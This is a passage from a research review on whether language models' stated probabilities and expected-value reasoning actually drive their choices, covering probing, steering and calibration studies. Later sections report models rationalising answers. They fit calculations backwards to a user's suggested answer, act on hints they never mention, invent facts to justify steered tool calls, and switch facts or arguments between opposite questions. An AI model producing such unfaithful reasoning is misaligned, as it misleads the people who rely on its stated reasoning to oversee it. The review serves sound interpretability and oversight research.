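The parameters α and β are fitted separately for each decision prompt, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. As with the switching points in the token gamble, the inferred threshold is the belief at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, where logit(z) = −α/β. A larger β makes the switch sharper. For example, α = 2.2 with β = 1 and α = 6.6 with β = 3 both give a threshold of about 10%, but at a belief of 20%, the model would act 69% of the time with the smaller β and 92% with the larger.

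If the model fits, a few answers about a case should reveal the hidden number z, and z should predict the rest, as it did for the most capable language models. Smolin and Wilder used these models' probability judgements to predict their decisions, and their decisions to predict their judgements. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The less capable models were much harder to predict.

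Smolin and Wilder also used the inferred thresholds to check whether the models followed the instructions. Of the three models they examined in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had thresholds close to the instructed ones under all three framings. Qwen3 32B's thresholds were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's were further off still. Weaker models also had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often required a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. This could reflect risk aversion, so Smolin and Wilder leave open whether it is a mistake.

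The agreement between framings is some of the best evidence that a strong model can turn payoffs into the right decision. A model given a 10% threshold only has to compare it with its estimate, but a model given payoffs of 9 points against 1 has to derive the threshold, calculate the expected value, or do something equivalent. The prompts asked for reasoning before each choice, so GPT-5.6 Terra may have written the calculation out. But Smolin and Wilder analysed only the answers, so their results do not show how the model reached them.

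### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the probability was about | What the prompt said about payoffs | Standard for agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer was right | Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold implied by the penalty | Poor on hard questions with high penalties |
| Barkan and colleagues | Whether the model could complete a task | Win or lose $1 | Threshold fitted to each model's choices | Close |
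| Yamin and colleagues | Whether a patient had a condition | Nothing | Sufficiency and monotonicity | Imperfect, but close for the strongest models |
| Smolin and Wilder | A patient, a player or an experiment | A threshold, a bet or relative costs | One hidden belief, plus the instructed threshold | Close for the strongest models |

Model strength explains part of the disagreement. Yamin and colleagues found better agreement in stronger models, as did Smolin and Wilder, and GPT-5.6 is newer than any model that Wang and colleagues tested. It might do better on RiskEval, but the other studies do not establish that it would, because they differ from RiskEval in other ways too.

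The task probably matters as well. In RiskEval, acting on a low probability means declining to answer a question, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models have a strong habit of answering. That habit does not favour either decision when the question is whether to screen a patient, because both yes and no are answers. The difference Wu and colleagues found between exam questions and boxes also suggests that the task matters, since the points were identical in both.

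The prompts also left different amounts of work to the model. Some of Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the threshold, while RiskEval's models had to work out a decision from the penalty. Wu and colleagues' stepwise prompt failed, which shows that spelling out the procedure is not always enough. Extreme penalties make the comparison even harder, because at a penalty of 100 a model needs to tell 95% confidence from 99%, while Smolin and Wilder's highest threshold was 33.3%.

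A fairer comparison would give the same models the same payoffs and use questions with known correct probabilities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses such a design, so unstated preferences or a different view of how the evidence arose cannot explain a bad decision.

### A common cause of the number and the action

A model's stated probabilities and its decisions could agree closely because a hidden belief produces both, so close agreement does not show that the stated number influences the decision.

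In two of the studies, the agreement cannot have come from the stated number. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and Smolin and Wilder collected their 16 main outputs with separate prompts, so a model deciding whether to screen a patient could not see the number it had given elsewhere. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model has the same structure, since it assumes that z produces each answer separately. Its success is evidence for a common cause, though the language model may still have written another estimate in the same reply as the decision and used that one.

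In the contracts experiment, the stated probability could more easily have affected the decision, because each model wrote it just before deciding. But the probability and the decision may still have had a common cause, or the model may have chosen a number to suit a decision it already favoured. Prompt chaining comes closer to making the number a cause, because the decision step receives a confidence estimate from the previous step. However, Wu and colleagues did not test whether changing that estimate would change the decision.

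Part of the common cause may be visible in text the model has written. In a further experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder had the models reason in words about how likely something was, five times for each of 30 cases per domain. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a numerical probability five times. Typically, about half the variance in the probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Because the case was the same each time, the differences in reasoning must have affected the probabilities through the text.

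The reasoning also affected decisions. Smolin and Wilder asked for all 16 outputs after each piece of reasoning. They could generally predict a model's decisions better from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from probabilities that followed different reasoning about the same case. What a model writes about a patient's age and medical history can therefore influence both the probability it states and its decision to screen. The stated probability itself could still have no effect on the decision. Testing whether it does would require changing that number and keeping the rest of the reasoning the same.

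## Decisions readable before the calculation is written

Researchers can look for a decision in a model's activations, including those from after it reads the question and before it writes anything. If the choice is already there, the written calculation may come too late to affect it. Three studies from 2026 found that models' choices were often readable before writing began or soon afterwards. None of the studies tested choices between gambles, so their findings apply to expected-value calculations only by analogy.

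### How researchers read a choice and try to change it

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for gambles, a researcher would give a model several hundred questions, each offering a gamble and a sure amount. She would let the model write its calculation and choose, and label each question with the choice. She would then go back to the last text token of each question, before the reply begins, and record the activations there in one layer of the network. This gives a long list of numbers, x, for each question. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

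P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

Training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on questions it was not trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can do well on its training questions by memorising them.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question on which the model gambled than to a randomly chosen one on which it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC differs from accuracy, the share of choices the probe predicts correctly. A probe that scored every refused gamble at 0.6 and every accepted one at 0.7 would have an AUC of 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would predict "gamble" every time.

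A high AUC means that the activations contain information about the coming choice in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The network may not use that information. To find out, researchers use steering. The direction they add is often the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations before gambling) − (average activations before refusing)

x′ = x + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards gambling, and a negative α pushes it away. Any large disturbance to the network can change its answer, so researchers also steer along an unrelated direction for comparison.

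### Tool calls predicted before reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose between calling a tool, such as a search function, and replying without one. It tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth.

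The early probe agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the later probe predicted the model's action almost perfectly. The early probe was therefore wrong in up to a fifth of cases. Some of these may be probe errors, and in others the model's decision may have changed during the reasoning.

The researchers then steered each model on 100 new requests per direction. With reasoning switched on and the strongest steering, they changed these shares of the decisions:

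| Model | Test | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The overall reported range is 7% to 79%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calls.

In Qwen3-4B, the strongest steering changed 26% to 62% of decisions with reasoning switched on, but only 18% to 29% with it off. If the model had fixed its decision before reasoning and the text only accompanied it, steering should have worked about as well in both cases. The researchers added the steering direction at every text token, so longer replies gave it more places to act, which could also explain the difference. Either way, what happened during the writing affected the decision.

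Steering also seems to have worked best on close decisions, judging by the length of the model's original reasoning. In all eight combinations of model, test and direction, that reasoning was longer on average for decisions that flipped than for those that did not, though in one combination the difference was negligible. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the original reasoning averaged 537 text tokens for the tool calls that steering prevented and 208 for those it did not.

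Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered reply with the original and sorted the differences into six categories. When steering induced a tool call, the model usually produced a made-up justification. The judges agreed on 58 such flips by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of them the model made up facts, settings or user wishes. In one case, a user asked for "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model replied that it could not play songs, while the steered model noted the same problem and then set the volume to 100.

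When steering prevented a tool call on the same test, the most common change was longer, more hesitant reasoning, which the judges found in 18 of the 27 flips they agreed on. In one example, the user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probability of a tool call, as estimated by the probe, was above 99.9%. The steered model reasoned that the tool might need the name of the state, concluded that the request was incomplete, and did not search.

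Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models often rationalise a flipped decision. That describes the "Baby Shark" reply well. In the salon reply, though, steering may have made the model hesitant, and the doubt it then wrote down may have stopped it from searching. The judges also knew the direction of the steering, which could have biased their classifications.

### Answers are harder to read where reasoning helps

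Cox and colleagues looked for early answers in their five small models by recording activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:". They built each probe from the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. Their results, averaged over the five models, are below.

| Type of question | AUC before reasoning | Effect of reasoning on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
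| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The probes were nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and weakest on logic, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that models work out the logical answers while they write. Within the logic task, however, the model that gained the most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B (24 points), also had the answers that were easiest to predict in advance (AUC 0.878).

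Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering by the same amount along random directions. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the researchers steered at every text token after the question, including those that stated the answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may have come from making one answer more likely just as the model stated it.

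In some flipped replies, the model stated a falsehood that supported its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that steering must have changed such answers without acting through the text, since the text still supported the old answer.

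That seems right for those replies, but many of the flips are poor evidence about ordinary decisions. A language model classified a random sample of 200 flips and found both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow in 108. These replies became more common as the steering grew stronger, so the steering was probably damaging the models' reasoning as well as changing their answers.

The method had little success on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were much harder to read in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more of them than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. If so, an expected-value calculation is more likely to affect the decision in a reasoning model. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two other reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering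 experiments because its mixture-of-experts architecture needs a different technique. The poor results on GPT-OSS 20B may therefore reflect the method rather than how reasoning models decide.

### Recall questions and harder problems

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. They used MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

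- A probe used the activations from all the text so far.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the reasoning so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could name an answer. On the science problems, all three began near chance and improved gradually. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A result near 0 means they rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the result was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science problems. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on the harder science problems.

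Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing without revealing that it is already confident. The monitor's lag alone does not show that the extra writing was useless, since a person checking a sum may also hold back the answer until the end. Their early-stopping test is stronger evidence that most of the extra writing was unnecessary for getting the answer right. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident cut the text by 68% on recall questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

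The model's expressions of doubt seemed to correspond to real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 replies to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In these replies, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% in the other replies. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the written change of mind came before or after the shift in the activations.

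One of the recall questions asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. So even on an easy question, a confident prediction made partway through the reasoning can still change.

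Boppana and colleagues also found that ordinary probes, which use the activations at a single token, did little better than guessing during the reasoning. This may explain why the AUC in the tool-calling experiment fell early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and later recovered. Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. But the models may have kept the same leaning throughout, with the relevant information in the activations at earlier tokens, which the probe did not use.

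### Whether a readable choice makes the calculation idle

When a probe can predict the choice before the model writes, the model may still not have made that choice. Even if it has, a calculation written afterward may still affect the choice.

A choice can be predictable even if the model has not made it yet. Suppose a model always writes out the expected values and always follows them. Its choice depends entirely on the calculation, but anyone who knows the question can work out in advance what it will choose. A probe might do the same. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the gamble beats a sure amount s when p × x > s, which is equivalent to

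log p + log x − log s > 0

This is a weighted sum, the kind of calculation a probe performs. If the activations contain something close to the logarithms of the three numbers, the probe could compare the expected values even if the network had not.

A probe can also succeed by detecting a simpler feature of the question. BFCL mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can, so the tool-calling probe may have detected a mismatch rather than a decision. Cox and colleagues accept that their probes probably detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than the answer itself. They argue that such a concept counts as a pre-committed answer if it is enough to determine the model's answer. But one of their questions involves an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, and a model may have detected that anachronism, which is the deciding fact, without yet having made the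 decision.

Questions that a model gets wrong help show whether a probe is predicting the model's choice or the correct answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations as it reasoned about MMLU questions. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. The probe was therefore not just solving the questions, although a tempting wrong option could also make a mistake predictable.

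Their other experiments show that a probe applied partway through the text may detect the next words instead of the final answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, and the researchers read its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activations before one mention with those from before another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

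Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on MMLU. The model's final answer was easier to read than the next option it would mention, and was readable before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues could not determine what caused the reversal, because the two experiments differed in model, task and probe. With gambles, reading the decision at the end of the question is safer, provided the model does not begin its reply by naming an option.

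A probe on the activations at the end of a question can detect at most the model's tendency to choose one option, because those activations are the same every time the model processes that question. If the model gambles in 30 of 50 attempts, the probe gives the same score before all 50. The attempts must differ because of the random sampling of tokens that follows. The sampling that determines the choice may occur during the calculation, or only when the model states its choice.

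A model's written reasoning can also change the answer it was leaning towards. When Cox and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B misleading reasoning, it changed 70% of its answers about anachronisms, although a probe had predicted those answers with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers describe such answers as "held defeasibly", or open to revision. On sports questions, the probe's AUC was 0.956, and replacing the model's reasoning with three dots changed 52% of its answers. The dots may have confused the model, since it got 78% of the questions right when the prompt asked only for an answer, but confusion is less likely to explain the effect of misleading reasoning.

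*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic. Probes could detect information about carried digits at the prompt, but when asked directly for the answer, the model usually couldn't give it reliably until near the end of its reasoning.

Steering does not close these gaps, because it could change the choice by changing the calculation. The calculation would then still drive the decision, even though the steering began before it. To separate this route from a direct effect on the choice, researchers could steer while the model writes and stop before it answers, which Cox and colleagues leave to future work. Another test would be to paste the steered text into an unsteered run.

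Another problem is how strongly the experiments steered the models. Esakkiraja and colleagues define a strength of 12 as adding twelve times the average difference between the activations that precede a tool call and those that precede none. They used strengths of up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. A model may never reach such a state without steering. At a strength of 4, steering changed only 10% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call. The direction clearly can affect tool calls, but the model's ordinary leanings may influence its decisions far less than these experiments suggest.

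Failed steering is no easier to interpret. Han and colleagues tried 400 times to change Qwen3.5-4B's answers at the point where it stated them, and never succeeded. They took this as a sign that their method was not working and drew no conclusion about how the model decides.

### What to expect with gambles

No published study appears to have read a model's choice between a gamble and a sure amount from its activations before the model wrote an expected-value calculation. The closest is probably *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which had models play simulated betting games. Its slot machine had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so the expected return on each dollar was 90 cents and the best policy was to stop.

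Lee and colleagues used the activations at the moment of each decision to predict what fraction of its money a model would bet. After they removed the influence of the model's balance and the round number, the predictions explained about 17% of the variation for Gemma-2-9B and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the direction that best predicted the bets did not change them, but steering along a direction built by comparing bold bets with cautious ones did. They conclude that the direction that predicts risk-taking is different from the one that controls the bet. A probe that predicted choices between gambles might likewise have found something the network does not use to choose.

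The results for other tasks suggest that choices between gambles should be easy to read in advance when the better option is obvious, and hard to read when the model has to work out the products. This prediction is untested. A 50% chance of 20 tokens against a sure 2 needs no careful arithmetic. Compare that with a choice between a sure 23 and this gamble:

0.37 × 46 + 0.28 × 19 + 0.35 × 3 = 23.39

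If a model cannot do these multiplications without writing them out, a probe at the end of the question should predict the model's decision little better than chance. Its predictions should improve as the products appear in the text.

A choice can be obvious because the EV margin is large or because the arithmetic is easy. The original token gamble beats a sure 9 by only one token, but halving 20 is so easy that the choice may be readable early. In the harder example, a rough estimate would be enough if the sure amount were 5 instead of 23. Model size should also affect which choices are readable early. When Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1, the largest model's final answers could be read almost from the start, while predictions of the answers of the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, were close to chance at first.

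If every question in such an experiment offered a 50% chance of 20 and only the sure amount varied, a probe could predict a risk-neutral model's choices from the sure amount alone. Gambles with several non-zero payoffs would be better, because taking logarithms would not turn the comparison into a simple sum. The experiment should also include questions on which the model chooses the lower expected value, to show whether the probe predicts the model's choice or the option with the higher expected value.

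Researchers would probably need a separate probe for each amount of reasoning as well. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used probes to predict models' choices in each round of a task with hidden odds. In a control that swapped the reasoning conditions, the probes lost almost all their predictive power.

Predicting a model's choice before it writes any calculation would be most informative on gambles whose expected values it cannot work out without writing. If a probe could still predict the choice on these gambles, the model's early leaning would have to rest on something other than the expected values, such as a preference for sure amounts. If the model also kept to that leaning whatever its calculation showed, there would be good reason to think the calculation did not affect the choice.

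## Calculations fitted to an answer already held

If a prompt leaves a model to estimate some of the probabilities or payoffs, the model can choose values that favour the option it was already likely to pick before it wrote anything. Every step of the calculation can then be valid even though the whole is a rationalisation.

Suppose a company asks a model whether to launch a product. A successful launch gains 100, a failed one loses 50, and the model has to estimate the probability of success, p. The expected value of launching is

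100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

so launching is better than doing nothing when p is above one in three. The model states that p is 0.40, gets +10 and recommends launching. In a new conversation, the company describes the same product but says that a failed launch would lose 100. The expected value is now 200p − 100, and the threshold is one half. This time the model states that p is 0.55, gets +10 again and recommends launching again.

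Neither calculation contains a mistake, and either estimate could be reasonable for a new product, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. A larger loss from failure is no reason to think failure less likely, and if p had stayed at 0.40, the second launch would have had an expected value of −20. The change in p is therefore evidence that the model fitted p to the decision.

In general, a model that wants a result of m from a launch that gains G or loses L has to state

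p = (L + m) / (G + L)

The table applies this to a gain of 100 and a result of +10.

| Loss if the launch fails | Threshold for p | Expected value if p stays at 0.40 | p needed for a result of +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | +25 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.33 | +10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −20 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.67 | −80 | 0.70 |

A model that follows its calculation should give about the same p in every row and stop recommending the launch once the loss exceeds about 67. A model that fits its calculation to an answer it already holds should recommend launching in every row, with p rising roughly as in the last column. The expected value need not be +10 each time, since any p above the threshold supports launching.

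Even when p is fixed, a model can fit the calculation to its answer if it can choose the payoffs. With p at 0.40 and a loss of 100, raising the gain for success from 100 to 175 brings the expected value back to +10. The model can also leave out a bad outcome.

### Asking for the probability before the payoffs

A researcher can test for this fitting by describing the launch without any payoffs and asking for the probability of success, p. In separate conversations, she gives the same description with different losses and asks for a calculation and a decision. If the payoffs are irrelevant to the odds, the average p should be the same in every version. The conversations have to be separate because a model that has its earlier estimate in context may repeat it, which would hide any tendency to fit. Someone who only wants a sound recommendation should instead have the model state p before it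 is given the payoffs, and keep to that estimate.

A change in the prizes may change what a rational chooser does, but it does not change her beliefs about the world. Decision theorists call this principle prize independence, and Yamin and colleagues describe it as a foundational implication of subjective probability.

The averages must include the replies that advise against launching. Suppose a model's estimates of p vary evenly between 0.30 and 0.60 across attempts, and it always follows its calculation. When the loss is 50, it recommends launching if p is above one in three, and the average p in those recommendations is about 0.47. When the loss is 100, p must be above one half, and the average is 0.55. Someone who looked only at recommendations to launch would see p rise with the loss, even though the model had not fitted its estimates to an answer. For the same reason, a single pair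 of replies like the ones above is weak evidence of fitting.

Even a real shift in the average may instead occur because high stakes distort the estimate itself. In economics, *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2023) models people whose biased beliefs have both benefits and drawbacks, and who may give an undesirable outcome a probability of zero. A language model with this bias would become more confident of success as the loss from failure grew, as would one that fitted its calculation to an answer it already held. But the wishful model's calculation could still drive its choice, even though it started from a biased number.

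Paying the company to hold back would help to distinguish wishful thinking from fitting the estimate to a recommendation already chosen. If the gain is 100, the loss is 50 and holding back earns a sure 25, launching is better only when p exceeds one half. The payment doesn't change what success or failure would bring, so wishful thinking gives the model no new reason to change its estimate of p, but fitting the estimate to a launch recommendation does.

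The test fails when the payoffs are evidence about the probabilities. A bookmaker who offers 50 to 1 on a horse evidently thinks it will lose, so a model that lowers its estimate in response is reasoning well. Similarly, a company that stands to lose more from a failed launch may have tested the product more thoroughly. The researcher can address this by stating that the payoffs were set by something unrelated to the product's prospects, such as a contract term drawn by lot.

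### What moves a model's stated probabilities

Wang and colleagues' RiskEval experiment comes close to the payoff-change test. If the models had been fitting their numbers to a decision to answer, their stated confidence should have risen with the penalty for a wrong answer, but it hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against fitting, because a model that never calculates an expected value has no calculation to fit.

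GPT-5.6 Terra's choices in Smolin and Wilder's experiment also count against the idea that the calculation is fitted to an answer already held. The choices changed when the payoffs moved the threshold, whereas a model that re-estimated the probability to protect a fixed decision would have kept it.

Yamin and colleagues asked the models again for the probability that a patient had a condition, this time telling them that the estimate would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reporting. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the new estimates differed from the old ones by about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt did. Llama 4 Scout's differed by substantially more. The prompt attached no new reward to either diagnosis, so the estimates didn't have to justify a decision, and stability is easier to achieve here than in the launch example.

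Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked at whether models favour good outcomes. For each of 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, they asked separately for the percentage chance of the good outcome and of the bad one. Their score is

skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Cho and Koshiyama count a positive skew as optimism and a negative skew as pessimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had a negative skew.

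That interpretation does not follow from the formula, which treats the two answers alike. A model has a skew of +10 whether it gives success 60% and failure 50% or the reverse. A model that was consistently too hopeful, giving success 80% and failure 20%, would have a skew of zero. The scores show that the two answers do not add up to 100%, but desirability may not be the reason.

They are still useful as a measure of how far a model can adjust its inputs to fit an answer. GPT-5.4's skew was +10. In the launch example, a model with that skew might put the chance of success at 40% when asked about success, and the chance of failure at 70% when asked about failure. With a loss of 50, the first answer gives an expected value of +10. The second implies a 30% chance of success and gives −5. The model could therefore support either decision using only probabilities it would have given anyway.

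Selective emphasis gives a model even more room to adjust p. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of background to their scenarios, such as that a founder had ten years of experience or none. Estimates were 20.5 points higher with the favourable sentence than with the unfavourable one for GPT-5.4, and 25.8 points higher for Claude Sonnet. A model that wrote only about the considerations on one side could therefore move p across a threshold without saying anything false. This room disappears when the prompt supplies the probability, since every model repeated the base rate in scenarios that stated it.

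### A calculation traced backwards

The clearest case of a model choosing an input to reach a given answer comes from arithmetic. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5. The model has no calculator and cannot work out such a cosine directly. The prompt also said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (In radians, the true value is about 0.755.)

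A reader would see a cosine followed by a multiplication. The researchers traced the 0.8 with an attribution graph, a map of which features in the network contributed to others and eventually to the next text token. In the graph, the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features that represented dividing 4 by 5, and those features fed into the digit 8. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get the intermediate number it needed, then presented that number as a cosine.

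The researchers checked the graph by suppressing features along this path. Suppressing the features for the 4, for dividing by 5 or for the result 0.8 weakened the features further along and made the model less likely to write a number beginning with 8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written calculation consistently ended at the new one.

Claude did not always work backwards from a suggested answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude taking the square root of 64, and it got the right answer whatever the user suggested. When the researchers asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and Claude appeared to be guessing.

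These are single examples that the researchers picked with a clear idea of what they would find, and they acknowledge that their method can miss parts of a computation. The examples still show that a model can work backwards from an answer. The step from 4 to 0.8 has the same form as the step from a result of +10 to a p of 0.55, although in the launch example nobody told the model which result to reach.

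### Hints that go unmentioned

Most other evidence of fitted reasoning comes from experiments in which researchers suggest an answer to a model and then check whether its stated reasoning mentions the suggestion. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the wording of a prompt can bias a model's answers without its explanations revealing the influence, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to reasoning models. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news article about their work, they added hints that pointed to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them in their chains of thought.

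How often models mention such cues depends heavily on the experiment. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention them significantly more often than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, and cites a figure of 39% for the same model from Chen and colleagues, who used different questions, hints and ways of judging the replies. Even on the same replies, two judging methods in *Lie to Me* gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

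A model may also mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. In a rough keyword count, *Lie to Me* found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. An expected-value calculation in the visible answer might therefore look independent of a suggestion that the model had discussed in its reasoning.

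Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied replies in which a model switched to the option suggested by a hint and justified it without acknowledging the hint. Probes on the model's activations could predict such replies before the model had written any reasoning. Like other probe results, this does not show that the model had already chosen its answer.

A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning without having worked backwards from it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hint as nudging the reasoning as the model writes. On this view, the hint might make a model dwell on a product's strengths, which would raise its estimate of p, and that estimate would then determine the decision. Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint works partly through text that never mentions it supports this view. The payoff-change test could help distinguish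 the two cases, because a nudge towards launching should raise p by about the same amount whatever the loss, while a model working backwards has to raise p further as a larger loss raises the threshold.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalisation where nobody had suggested an answer. They asked 15 models yes-or-no questions in opposite pairs, such as whether one film came out later than another and whether the second came out later than the first. Answering yes to both, or no to both, is a contradiction. They asked each question ten times, and flagged a pair if three conditions held:

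- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged 13.5% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet limited to a small amount of reasoning. All six models are now old. They estimate that about 2% of the questions may still be ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates could reflect ambiguous questions.

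In many of the flagged pairs, the model changed its facts between questions. For example, it would give a film one release date for the first question and another for the second, so that both dates supported the same answer. This is the closest parallel to stating p as 0.40 in one conversation and 0.55 in another, because each comparison is valid and only the inputs differ.

In other pairs, the model changed its argument. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it claimed that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. A model could do the same with a gamble, comparing expected values when they support its choice and declaring them irrelevant when they do not.

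Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the changes in facts are too systematic to come from differences in recall. The wording of a question may affect which date the model recalls, and the answer may then follow from that date. But the model often gives the right value in one version of a question and a wrong one in the version where the right value would contradict its usual answer. They could also partly read the model's leaning towards yes or no from its activations before the reasoning began. The cases in which the model kept its facts and switched arguments are stronger evidence, because differences in recall cannot explain them. But for the typical model these made up only 18% of flagged pairs, while 52% involved changed facts alone.

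More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when the researchers raised its reasoning allowance from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when the allowance was small, but with the larger allowance it wrote more and invented reasons for a yes or a no.

### From suggested answers to open decisions

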